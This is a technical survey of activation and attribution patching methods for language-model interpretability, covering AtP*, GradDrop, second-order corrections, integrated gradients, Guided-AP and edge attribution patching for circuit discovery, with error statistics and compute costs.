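For the city pair in Pythia-12B, ordinary attribution patching ranked many queries and keys far below their rank by exact effect. Patching many of these could change the head's attention weights considerably, as expected if saturation were the cause. The attention repair corrected most of the misses, and GradDrop added little for these components. For neurons, which the attention repair does not affect, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the largest misses.

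The comparison of search costs mentioned earlier includes the passes spent on the estimates themselves. A perfect ranking would find the top K components in K forward passes. The alternatives that patch groups work in three ways:

- "Blocks" sorts the components into fixed random groups, patches each group as a unit, and then checks the members of the groups with the largest effects.
- "Hierarchical" puts groups inside larger groups and works down from the top. If only one component had any effect, splitting each group into three would find it among a million in at most 39 passes.
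- "Subsampling" patches many random subsets and compares the results with and without each component.

All three methods assume that the effect of patching a group is roughly the sum of its members' effects, so opposed effects within a group can hide an important member. Real models also have many components with small but nonzero effects. Ordinary attribution patching did better than all three, and AtP\* did better still on some single pairs, mainly when the goal was to find every top component. The remaining misses mattered much less when finding 90% of the top components was enough, which shows that they were a small minority.

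### Where the repairs did not pay

GradDrop runs its backward passes before any checking starts, so they are wasted if there is no serious cancellation to correct. AtP\* looked worse than the attention repair alone on a summary measure that gives similar weight to finding the first few components and the first few thousand.

Averaging over many prompt pairs also reduced the benefit of GradDrop. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair, so a neuron whose effects cancel on one pair may still get a high estimate on others. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest AtP\* for a single pair. When averaging over many pairs, they suggest the attention repair without GradDrop for the parts of attention heads, and ordinary attribution patching for neurons.

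A later test supports this caution about neurons. Zhang and colleagues used both methods to rank the MLP neurons in three layers of Gemma-2-9B. They then measured the exact effects of the highest-ranked neurons and kept the ordinary estimates for the rest. The table shows the remaining error as a share of the total size of all exact effects.

| Task | Error, ordinary ranking | Error, AtP\* ranking | Seconds per layer, ordinary | Seconds per layer, AtP\* |
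|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 1.292% | 1.286% | 2.61 | 3.46 |
| Factual completion | 1.725% | 1.721% | 1.29 | 2.69 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.909% | 0.898% | 1.67 | 2.62 |

The AtP\* ranking gave almost no improvement and took 33% to 109% longer. But the error measure sums the errors of all 14,336 neurons in a layer, so correcting the estimates for a few missed neurons would hardly change it unless their effects were very large. The attention repair also could not help, because neurons have no queries or keys. The result is good evidence against using GradDrop to reduce the overall error for neurons, but weaker evidence about whether it can find individual missed neurons.

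GradDrop has also had little testing across model families. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of thirteen methods for finding circuits. It lists seven as validated only on GPT-2 and the indirect-object task, including "atp-gd", which is presumably attribution patching with GradDrop.

### Checking components in order of rank

Nanda recommends exact activation patching of the top-ranked components as one safeguard. This step, which Kramár and colleagues call verification, takes far less compute to correct false positives than to correct false negatives.

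Suppose there are a million neurons and the experimenter can run only 1,000 exact patches. If 50 of the 1,000 top-ranked neurons turn out to have negligible effects, these false positives have used up 50 runs, and the experimenter now knows they are negligible. But if a neuron with a large effect ranks 400,000th, reaching it would take another 399,000 runs, and none of the first 1,000 results would reveal it. A large number of false positives could also push important components below the cut-off.

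Many misses are less extreme. Zhang and Wang report that head 4.11 in GPT-2 ranked seventh by exact effect on the indirect-object task but 27th by estimated effect, because the estimate was less than a quarter of the exact effect. Wang and colleagues had already identified this head as part of the circuit. Checking only the top 20 heads by estimate would miss it, but checking the top 30 would find it.

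Verifying a component with a single exact patch can also miss its contribution. Kramár and colleagues suggest that GradDrop may partly compensate for self-repair, since one of its passes ignores the later layer that makes up for the patched component, which would raise the component in the ranking. But an exact patch would let that layer respond again and could show only a small effect, so an experimenter who expects self-repair should also patch the later layer before discarding the component.

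### Bounding the largest missed effect

The other safeguard estimates how large an effect could still be hidden among the unchecked components. The experimenter sets aside the top-ranked components and patches random subsets of the rest, including each component independently with a small probability p. Kramár and colleagues tried p = 0.01 and p = 0.03 when they used subsampling to rank components.

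For each component, let D be the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't. Both groups contain the other components at the same rate, so if effects are additive, the other components' contributions cancel on average and D estimates the component's own effect. Every run provides information about every component, because each one is either in the subset or not.

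The next step is to allow for chance. Let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of subsets with and without the component, and let s₁ and s₀ be the standard deviations of their effects. The standard error of D is

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

A statistical test usually starts from the assumption that there is no effect. Here the assumption to reject is that the component's effect is at least some threshold θ, because the aim is to rule out a large one. The test statistic is

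t = (θ − |D|)/SE

If t is large enough, an effect of size θ would be unlikely to produce a difference as small as |D|. For a single component at 99% confidence, the lowest threshold the test rejects is about |D| + 2.36 × SE when n₁ is around 100. The bound for the whole remainder is the highest of these thresholds across its components.

Testing many components requires no further correction. The experimenter can declare that no effect reaches θ only after rejecting, for every component, the possibility that its effect does. If one component's effect does reach θ, its own test has at most a 1% chance of missing it, so the chance of wrongly declaring that none does is also at most 1%.

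As an example, take 20,000 unchecked components, p = 0.01 and 10,000 random subsets. Each component appears in about 100 subsets and is absent from about 9,900. If the subset effects have a standard deviation of 0.2, then

SE = √(0.04/100 + 0.04/9,900) ≈ 0.020

Suppose the largest observed |D| is 0.08. The bound is then 0.08 + 2.36 × 0.020, or about 0.13. If the checked components have effects of 0.5 or more, the experimenter can be fairly confident of not having missed a comparable one. The 0.08 may be only noise, because the largest of 20,000 noisy differences would be about four standard errors even if no component had an effect. Using four times as many subsets would halve the standard error and could lower the bound to about 0.06. But if one component had an effect of 0.10, the bound should settle near 0.10 with more subsets.

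Kramár and colleagues saw both patterns after setting aside the top 1,024 components. In one case, the bound came close to the largest missed effect fairly early. In another, which had no large missed effect, the bound kept falling as they added subsets.

For a single prompt pair, the saving in runs is modest, since checking all 20,000 components in the example would take only twice as many. With 100 pairs, exact checks would take two million runs, whereas the random-subset procedure doesn't have to be repeated for every pair, because each subset can use a different one. Differences between pairs may increase the standard deviation and require more subsets.

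The bound depends on effects being roughly additive. If components interact in pairs, the expected value of D differs from the component's own effect by p times the sum of its interactions with the others. For example, if p = 0.01 and the interactions sum to −5, a component with an effect of 0.10 has an expected D of 0.05. A smaller p reduces this bias, but each component then appears in fewer subsets, which increases the standard error.

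The test also assumes that the subset effects are approximately normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found that this tended to hold in the data they inspected. They note that a bootstrap test, which resamples the observed effects, may be more reliable but takes more compute.

For a set of prompts, the bound applies to the average effect. A neuron that responds to one name might have an effect of 1 on one prompt pair out of 100 and none on the others. Its average effect is 0.01, well within the bound of 0.13, even though it could determine the answer on that prompt.

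## Large patches and downstream curvature: measuring and correcting the error

AtP\* corrects bad estimates caused by saturated attention or cancelling effects. Zhang and Wang instead calculate the largest term that attribution patching leaves out, whatever its cause, and use it to correct an estimate and to judge how far to trust it.

### The curvature term

Let δ = a′ − a be the change that a patch makes to an activation. As before, M is the output measure and H describes how its slopes change. The exact effect of the patch is

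exact effect = δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the attribution-patching estimate. The curvature term, ½ δᵀHδ, accounts for a slope that changes at a constant rate along the patch, and the remainder covers any departure from that constant rate. If H changes by at most L per unit of distance between a and a′, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the patch. Halving the length of the patch therefore halves the first term, divides the curvature term by four, and divides the bound on the remainder by eight.

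Adding the curvature term to the ordinary estimate gives the second-order estimate. Computing all of H would be expensive. For the 768 numbers that an MLP layer of GPT-2 small adds to the residual stream, H has almost 590,000 entries. But the curvature term needs only the product Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product, which takes one extra backward pass:

1. Run a forward and a backward pass to get the gradient, keeping a record of how the program computed it.
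2. Multiply the gradient by δ, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the products. This gives the ordinary estimate, a single number.
3. Run a second backward pass from this number, treating δ as a constant. The result is Hδ.
4. Multiply Hδ by δ in the same way, halve the total, and add it to the ordinary estimate.

When the patch is large, the curvature at its starting point may poorly approximate the curvature along the rest of the path. A multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and recalculates the slope and curvature at the start of each. This divides the bound on the remainder by K², so five steps reduce it to 1/25.

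### Averaging the slope along the patch

Integrated gradients avoids curvature altogether by sampling the slope at several points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method for a network's inputs. It averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input, and the resulting scores add up to the total change in output. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, apply the same idea to a single internal component:

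estimate = (a′ − a) · (average of ∇M at points between a and a′)

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) describes a procedure in which the experimenter sets the component to an intermediate value, recomputes the output measure, and runs a backward pass from it to get the slope. After repeating this for about ten values, the experimenter averages the slopes and multiplies the average by the full change in activation. With enough values, the result equals the exact effect, because the slopes along the path add up to the total change in the output measure.

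One can check an implementation on a linear function, where the estimate must equal the exact effect. The formula printed in that paper fails this check because it sums 11 slopes and divides by 10, although the text describes a mean.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that some other versions of integrated gradients move the model's input embeddings gradually from one prompt to the other and let the component change along with everything else. These versions estimate the component's share of the total change in output, not the effect of patching it alone.

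The earlier sigmoid example, where the output is 10 × sigmoid(a), shows how the methods compare.

| Estimate | Patch from 4 to 0 | Patch from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | −0.71 | 10.0 |
| Second-order, one step | −2.07 | 10.0 |
| Second-order, two steps | −4.39 | 5.50 |
| Second-order, four steps | −4.79 | 4.91 |
| Average slope at four midpoints | −4.83 | 4.83 |
| Exact effect | −4.82 | 4.82 |

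For the patch from 4, one second-order step recovers less than half of the effect, because most of the rise in slope comes later on the path. For the patch from 0, the curvature term is zero and corrects nothing, because the curve changes there from bending upward to bending downward. Taking several steps fixes both cases. The midpoint average is slightly more accurate here than four second-order steps and uses half as many backward passes.

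### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises in the rest of the network, not at the patched component. For MLP neurons recorded before their nonlinear function, they compared the second derivative of the output measure with that of the function itself. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 across three model families, and their correlation was 0.04. Using the function's second derivative as a correction produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

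This comparison is less decisive than it looks. Let z be the neuron's input and f its nonlinear function. By the chain rule, the curvature of the output measure with respect to z is

M″ × f′(z)² + M′ × f″(z)

where M′ and M″ are the slope and curvature of the output measure with respect to the neuron's output. The first term comes from the downstream network and the second from the neuron's own function. But Zhang and Wang's local correction uses f″(z) without the factor M′, which differs in size and sign between neurons. Leaving it out could destroy the correlation even if all the curvature came from the neuron's function.

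They also found that in Pythia-410M, the median error of the first-order estimate was 35.2% for neurons recorded before the activation function and 4.3% for neurons recorded after it. An exact patch has the same effect at either point, so most of the 35.2% probably came from the neuron's own activation function. Recording neurons after the function, as Kramár and colleagues do, avoids this error without any second-order calculation.

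For other components, Zhang and Wang are right almost by definition, because any nonlinearity that could cause an error lies downstream of the patched head output, MLP output or residual-stream state. The error also depends strongly on the size of the patch. In Pythia-410M, the median first-order error was 4.1% for heads and 45.4% for residual-stream states. The second-order estimate reduced these to 1.1% and 13.6%.

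The length of the downstream path also seems to matter, at least in GPT-2. Zhang and Wang estimated L, the rate at which the curvature changes, for every head, and found that the median fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. They found no clear trend across layers in Gemma-2-2B.

Large patches in early layers may be hard to estimate for another reason. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes "activation plateaus", where small changes to a normal activation have little effect downstream. The plateaus are more pronounced when the effect is measured further from the change. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) studies them by replacing the state after the first layer with 50 blends of the states from two prompts and recording how far the final state moves.

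On a plateau, the slope and the curvature are both close to zero. A large patch could move the activation to another plateau with a different output, yet the first- and second-order estimates of its effect would still be close to zero. This is a conjecture, since neither work measures the errors of attribution patching.

### Errors for the most important heads

Zhang and Wang tested models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They corrupted indirect-object prompts by swapping the names, and factual and later-year prompts by replacing the token at position 3 with a random one. Their main measure, the top-5 error, is the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of exact effects.

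| Model and task | First-order | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2, later year | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
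| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

Five second-order steps worked very well on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to unusually large patches, for which a correction based on the curvature at the starting point overshoots. Using three or more steps brought the error back down, but even five steps left it only slightly below the first-order error.

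The paper's text states that one step lowers the top-5 error by 72–90% for attention heads, but these figures match the median improvement over all heads and prompts. Most heads have little effect on the answer, and their first-order estimates already had median errors of only 4–7%. For the top five heads, one step lowered the error by between 4% and 62% in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and task. The exceptions were Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task and Gemma-2-2B on the later-year task, where the error fell by 92%.

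### Why the factual estimates stay wrong

The correction barely helped on factual prompts, and Zhang and Wang don't explain why. The top-5 error in Llama-3.1-8B was still 48.7% after five steps, and in Gemma-2-9B it fell only from 60.8% to 56.9%.

For a single head, integrated gradients must approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. Yet on the three factual tasks where it was tested, its error was within about half a percentage point of the five-step method's error, even though the two methods calculate the effect differently. In Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, using more points didn't reduce the error, which was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35.

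When two methods agree this closely, both have probably followed the curve accurately. The remaining gap would then mean that the effect they estimate differs from the one the exact patch measured. Rounding is one possible cause. Zhang and Wang kept gradients in 32-bit precision but used mixed precision elsewhere, and rounding can distort an exact effect because it is the difference between two outputs that may be nearly equal. Patching slightly different positions for the estimate and the exact patch would also leave a gap that no correction could close.

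A second possibility is that the output jumps over an interval so narrow that both methods miss it, as might happen at the edge of a plateau. Running integrated gradients with several hundred points on one badly estimated head could distinguish the two explanations. If the result settles on a value other than the exact effect, the two calculations must differ somewhere.

The problem may also come from the random replacement token, not from factual recall. Zhang and Wang ran a separate test with matched prompts, such as prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. One second-order step lowered the average error by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M. But that average covers all heads, so it doesn't show how well the method estimated the five most important ones.

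### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term as a warning sign. Their reliability score compares its size with that of the first-order estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |δ · ∇M(a)|

Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. If R is 0.1, the curvature term would change the estimate by 10%, and if R is 1, it would double the estimate or cancel it.

In 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a score above 0.3 flagged 40% of all estimates. It caught 89% of the estimates with errors over 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. In 1,000 estimates, that means about 400 flags, of which 144 are correct. About 18 of the 600 unflagged estimates also have errors over 50%, so the absence of a flag is more informative than a flag.

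The score performed much better on the three quarters of components with the largest effects. Among these, a bad estimate had a higher score than a good one more than 97% of the time in every model evaluated. Across all components in Pythia-410M, the figure was 70%.

For example, head 4.11 in GPT-2 was correctly flagged, with a score of 1.32. Attribution patching had ranked it 27th instead of seventh. One second-order step raised its estimate from 0.174 to 0.404, which moved it up to 12th but was still well short of the exact value of 0.765.

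The score can also fail completely. In the sigmoid example, the patch from 4 has a score of 1.9, which correctly indicates an unreliable estimate. The patch from 0 has a score of zero, although its estimate is more than twice the exact effect. The score can also be huge for a component whose first-order estimate is near zero, even if its exact effect is negligible.

### When a correction takes more compute than an exact patch

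Zhang and Wang call integrated gradients infeasible for Llama-3.1-8B. With 1,024 heads and ten points per head, it takes 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. But patching every head exactly takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt. Since a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, integrated gradients takes about 30 times as much compute as the exact patching it approximates.

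The second-order correction has the same problem. For one component, it takes a forward pass and two backward passes, or about five times the compute of an exact patch. Either method can save compute only if one calculation serves many components.

Zhang and Wang describe such a shared calculation, in which a single Hessian-vector product covers all components, but each component's share then includes its interactions with all the others. In the earlier example where the output is p × q, patching p alone has no effect and p's own curvature is zero, but the shared calculation gives p a correction of ½. The corrections for p and q add up to the effect of patching both.

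These interactions can be much larger than the curvature the experimenter wants to measure. On the indirect-object task in Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the median head's combined interactions were 5.8 times as large as its own curvature when they included 32 heads, and 77 times when they included all 1,152. Giving every component's δ a random sign makes the interactions cancel on average, but the average converges slowly. At a ratio of 77, it takes about 6,000 products to reduce the noise to the size of the curvature itself, while patching all the heads exactly takes 1,152 runs.

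Integrated gradients has a similar difficulty. Marks and colleagues point out that one calculation can cover any number of components that don't depend on each other, such as the neurons in a layer. But if the components all move together, each score is a share of the effect of patching them jointly. In the earlier example, where the output is 10 × sigmoid(a + b), each neuron gets a score of 2.41, but patching either one alone has an effect of 3.81.

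The shared version may still be useful for small models. Marks and colleagues studied learned features in Pythia-70M. These features are directions that an auxiliary network extracts from the activations. First-order estimates were accurate except in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where they were too small. Ten-point integrated gradients significantly improved these estimates.

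Separate corrections can take longer than exact patching. In Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues needed 169 seconds per layer to correct 256 neurons with five second-order steps on the indirect-object task, while exact patching of all 14,336 neurons in a layer took 125 seconds. In a test on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as 15 exact patches, partly because they ran the patches in batches of 16 and the products one at a time.

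### Estimating the error from a few exact patches

Since exact patches are relatively cheap, Zhang and colleagues use them to learn about the errors of other estimates. An exact patch reveals not only a component's effect but also how far its first-order estimate was off. If other components have similar errors, one measurement can help to correct many estimates. Their method, Guided-AP, works as follows for a single prompt pair, with a budget of 256 exact patches per layer:

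1. Estimate the effects of all neurons with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups. Patch eight random neurons from each group.
3. Subtract the estimate from the exact effect for each of these 64 neurons, and take the median of the differences.
4. Use the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Add the median difference to the estimates of all neurons that remain unpatched.

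Suppose five unpatched neurons have errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and −0.01, whose absolute values sum to 0.14. Adding 0.03 to each estimate reduces that sum to 0.07.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with spending the same running time entirely on the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP lowered the total error by 17% on the indirect-object task, 20% on subject–verb agreement and 26% on factual completion. The reductions were 11–24% in Qwen3-14B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B. Part of the gain depends on numerical precision, since the improvement on Gemma's indirect-object task fell from 17% to 10% when they recomputed the exact effects with a more precise final step.

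The sample has to represent the neurons being corrected. Calculating the median from the neurons with the largest estimates instead increased the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on Gemma's indirect-object task. The median is also safer than the mean, because a few neurons have very large errors that would distort the mean.

Adding the same number to every estimate hardly changes the ranking of the unpatched neurons. The correction therefore makes the estimates more accurate but does little to help find important neurons that attribution patching missed. An experimenter who only wants the ten largest effects can skip it, since patching the neurons with the largest estimates already finds nearly all of them.

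### Learning errors across prompts

The second version of Guided-AP learns a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested it on attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model and task, they ran 1,600 exact patches on 50 groups of prompts and calculated the average error for each patched head. They then added that error to the head's average estimate on 100 new groups, without any further patches.

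On factual completion, this correction lowered the error of the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, even though fewer than a fifth of the heads had been patched. The errors recurred from prompt to prompt. When the first 50 groups were split into halves, the heads' errors in one half had a correlation of about 0.8 with their errors in the other. The correction works for any recurring error, including errors that second-order methods cannot remove.

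The correction can also make the estimates worse. On the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error of the average effects by 52%. Zhang and colleagues had patched the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt, so a head's measurements came mainly from prompts on which its estimate was unusually large. Its average error on those prompts may differ from its error on a typical prompt. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If a head's true average error is 0.1, a correction of 0.15 reduces the size of the error to 0.05, but a correction of 0.25 increases it to 0.15.

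Choosing prompts at random would avoid this bias, but more of the patches would go to heads with little effect. The correction made no clear difference on subject–verb agreement.

Learning the errors also takes compute up front. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues projected that it would take about 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much compute as the learning used. For an analysis of 100 prompts, patching the components with the largest estimates was better in every setting.

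The measured errors can also be used to choose which components to patch on later prompts, with mixed results. With 16 patches per prompt over a projected 10,000 prompts, choosing components this way lowered the error by 12% on the indirect-object task in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% on the same task in Qwen2.5-7B. On factual completion, it raised the error by about a fifth in both models.

### A model whose estimates were unrelated to the exact effects

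All these corrections assume that the first-order estimates are a reasonable starting point. The robot-control study *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* shows that this assumption can fail for a whole model. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 in π0.5, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The largest discrepancies occurred when the corrupted instruction reversed a direction, such as by swapping "left" and "right". In four layers of π0.5, the estimated effects were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, whereas the exact effects were negative and at least 38 times as large in magnitude. These cases don't explain the whole failure, though. Excluding them raised the rank correlation from 0.10 to 0.25 but barely changed the ordinary correlation, which went from 0.09 to 0.10.

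The output measure may have contributed. The study used the squared difference between the model's predicted movement and a recorded demonstration. A squared error is almost flat near its minimum, so if the prediction is already close to the demonstration, the slope poorly predicts the effect of a large patch. For example, if a patch increases the difference from 0.1 to 0.5, the squared error rises by 0.24, but the first-order estimate is only 0.08. The measure alone cannot explain the contrast between the models, since the study used it for both. The models also differ in how instructions enter the part that generates movements.

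An experimenter can detect such a failure early by patching a small sample of components from different layers, with a range of estimated effects, for each new model and type of corruption. If the estimates in the sample are unrelated to the exact effects, they are not useful for ranking the remaining components.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Large patches, such as residual-stream states or whole MLP outputs | Exact patching, since there are usually few of them |
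| All heads, on a small number of prompts | Exact patching |
| Neurons or features, when only the largest effects matter | First-order estimates, then exact patches for the highest-ranked components |
| Neurons or features, when the size of every effect matters | First-order estimates with a shared correction from a random sample |
| Average effects over thousands of similar prompts | First-order averages with a correction for each component, learned from randomly chosen prompts |
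| Many features in a small model, when a joint patch of each layer is acceptable | Integrated gradients with about ten points |

Zhang and Wang instead recommend one second-order step for models with at least 8 billion parameters, and five steps or ten-point integrated gradients for smaller ones. Their comparison counts backward passes per component and leaves out exact patching. For a single component, exact patching takes less compute than either method and has no approximation error. Zhang and Wang do agree that first-order estimates are sufficient for neurons recorded after their nonlinear function.

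Every method is slower on a larger model. The main effect is that experimenters have time for fewer exact patches, which makes a shared correction more attractive. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-32B, Guided-AP took 3.5 to 6.5 seconds per layer on four GPUs. Patching only the neurons with the largest estimates took 6 to 15 times as long to reach the same accuracy.

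## From component scores to circuits

A ranking of heads or neurons shows which parts of a model affect a behaviour, but not how information passes between them. A circuit is a set of components and connections that should reproduce the behaviour without the rest of the model. Automated methods usually score every connection and keep those with the highest scores. Even if the scores are accurate, the circuit may not reproduce the behaviour, because each score measures the effect of removing one connection, while building the circuit removes thousands at once.

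### Edge attribution patching

Components read from and write to the residual stream, so each one has a connection, or edge, to every later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if a head's query, key and value count as separate inputs. Patching the edge from u to v changes only the copy of u's output that v reads. This is path patching with one sender and one receiver, and it takes one run per edge.

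Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all these effects together with edge attribution patching (EAP):

score(u→v) = [z′(u) − z(u)] · ∇M(input of v)

Here z(u) and z′(u) are u's outputs in the clean and corrupted runs, and the gradient is the slope of the output measure M with respect to v's input in the clean run. Suppose the corrupted prompt changes a head's output by (1, −2), and the gradients at the inputs of two later heads are (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.05). The scores are −1.5 and 0, so by this estimate the change affects M through the first later head but not the second. EAP needs no more passes than ordinary attribution patching.

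To select a circuit, Syed and colleagues average the absolute scores over many prompt pairs and keep the k edges with the highest averages. Using absolute values keeps edges that lower the right answer's score, such as those from the negative name movers. The method cannot use KL divergence from the clean output as its measure, because this divergence is at its minimum in the clean run, where all its gradients are therefore zero.

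### Why rough scores can still find the right edges

The main earlier method was ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), by Conmy and colleagues. It works backward from the output, patching each edge in turn and removing those that change the output by less than a threshold. Removed edges stay removed during later tests. ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of components, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues state.

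"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" compared edge attribution patching (EAP) with ACDC on three tasks: indirect object identification, greater-than and Python docstring completion. It treated circuits that researchers had found by hand as correct, and measured how many of their edges each method recovered at each false-positive rate. EAP did best on two of the tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did best on the other.

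EAP's scores nevertheless matched the exact effects poorly. On the docstring task, a linear fit between the two had an R² of 0.27 and a slope of 0.531, from which Syed and colleagues infer that EAP overestimates effects about twofold. The slope alone does not support this. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and the slope of a least-squares line is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, so the standard deviations must be about equal. Swapping the two variables would give a slope of 0.51, which by the same reasoning would mean that EAP underestimates effects twofold. Better evidence of overestimation comes from the edges with the most extreme scores, where the output curve flattens as the activation moves from clean to corrupted.

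Selection depends only on which edges score above the cut-off. For example, four edges might have exact effects of 1.0, 0.6, 0.02 and 0.01, and estimates of 0.5, 1.4, 0.05 and 0.03. The estimates are far off and put the top two edges in the wrong order, but keeping the two edges with the highest estimates still gives the right pair. On the indirect-object task, only six edges with scores beyond ±0.25 were not in the known circuit. On the docstring task, running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges it kept gave better results than EAP alone.

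### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Agreement with a hand-made circuit is a weak test, since that circuit may contain mistakes and new behaviours have none. Researchers therefore also run the circuit by itself. They keep its edges clean, corrupt all others, and calculate its faithfulness:

f(C) = [M(C) − M(∅)] / [M(N) − M(∅)]

M(C) is the output measure for the circuit, M(N) for the full model, and M(∅) for the model with everything corrupted. If the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, −2.0 with everything corrupted and 3.1 for the circuit, faithfulness is (3.1 + 2.0)/(4.0 + 2.0) = 0.85.

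Completeness concerns what the circuit leaves out. One test corrupts the circuit and keeps the rest of the model clean. If the logit difference is then 1.0, the remainder has a faithfulness of (1.0 + 2.0)/6.0 = 0.5, where 0 would be ideal. Half the behaviour remains without the circuit, so the model has other ways to produce the answer. Wang and colleagues' test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the model, is stricter but requires choosing which heads to remove.

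A minimal circuit has no unnecessary parts, but minimality conflicts with completeness when a model has redundant parts. For example, removing a group of edges might lower the circuit's logit difference from 3.1 to 3.04, and its faithfulness only from 0.85 to 0.84. The group seems unnecessary by this measure, but it may be a backup that a complete circuit should include.

### EAP-IG and the edges that matter most

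Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found that EAP circuits could overlap heavily with known circuits and still be unfaithful. Their method, EAP-IG, replaces the gradient from the clean run with an average over blends of the two prompts:

score(u→v) = [z′(u) − z(u)] · (1/m) Σ ∇M(input of v, at e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), summed over k = 1 to m

where e and e′ are the clean and corrupted prompts' embeddings. With m = 5, it needs five backward passes. As with other methods that blend the input embeddings, the scores do not approach exact single-edge effects as m grows. But the blends usually have nonzero slopes even for KL divergence, so EAP-IG can use that measure.

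Hanna and colleagues built circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small. They added edges by greedy search, then removed any component left without inputs or outputs.

| Task | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|
| Indirect object | EAP and EAP-IG level off at 0.6 with logit difference; exact scores exceed 0.8 |
| Gender bias | Both exceed 0.8 but do worse than exact scores up to 500 edges |
| Later year | EAP-IG about 0.1 above EAP in small circuits |
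| Country of a capital | EAP-IG at least 0.2 above EAP at all sizes |
| Subject–verb agreement | EAP completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges |
| Category of an object | EAP-IG with KL divergence fully faithful at 2,000 edges; EAP only halfway |

The subject–verb result shows how a few bad scores can ruin a circuit. EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, although high faithfulness depended on it. It also kept many heads but none of their inputs. These heads receive only corrupted information, so Hanna and colleagues removed them, which left the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty.

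EAP-IG's advantage came from the top-ranked edges, where its top 50 or so overlapped more with those of exact patching than EAP's did. Its total error was not consistently lower than EAP's, and EAP's ranking of all the edges agreed better with the exact one, but most of those edges hardly matter.

### Why exact scores are not enough

On the object-category task, circuits built from exact scores were less faithful than the best EAP-IG circuits. An exact score correctly measures the effect of a single edge, but a circuit's faithfulness depends on the joint effects of its edges. If two edges form an OR gate, both score zero when noised one at a time, so selecting edges by score drops both and loses the signal they carry.

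The 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs that could interact, too many to measure. Zhang and Wang's second-order correction leaves these interactions out. On the later-year task in GPT-2, it raised the overlap between the chosen heads and the five heads with the largest exact effects from 70.1% to 83.2%. However, it cannot guarantee that the chosen heads together reproduce the behaviour.

### Changing the rules of the backward pass

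RelP and GIM keep EAP's basic calculation but alter the gradient as it passes back through certain steps.

| Step in the model | RelP | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Scaling factor held constant | Scaling factor held constant |
| Attention weights | Held constant | Slope calculated from flattened weights |
| Query × key | No gradient passes | Gradient halved |
| Weights × values | Gradient passes to the values only | Gradient halved |
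| MLP nonlinearity | Ratio of output to input held constant | Ordinary gradient |
| Gated MLP product | Gradient halved | Gradient halved |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took RelP's rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides an output score among a network's inputs so that the shares add up to the total. Experimenters can choose between several further rules for linear layers, so each architecture needs some adaptation. RelP achieves the close match to exact patching described earlier with only two forward passes and one backward pass. However, its attention rule stops gradients from reaching the queries and keys, so RelP cannot credit an S-inhibition head for changing where the name movers attend. This may help explain why its gains were smaller for attention outputs.

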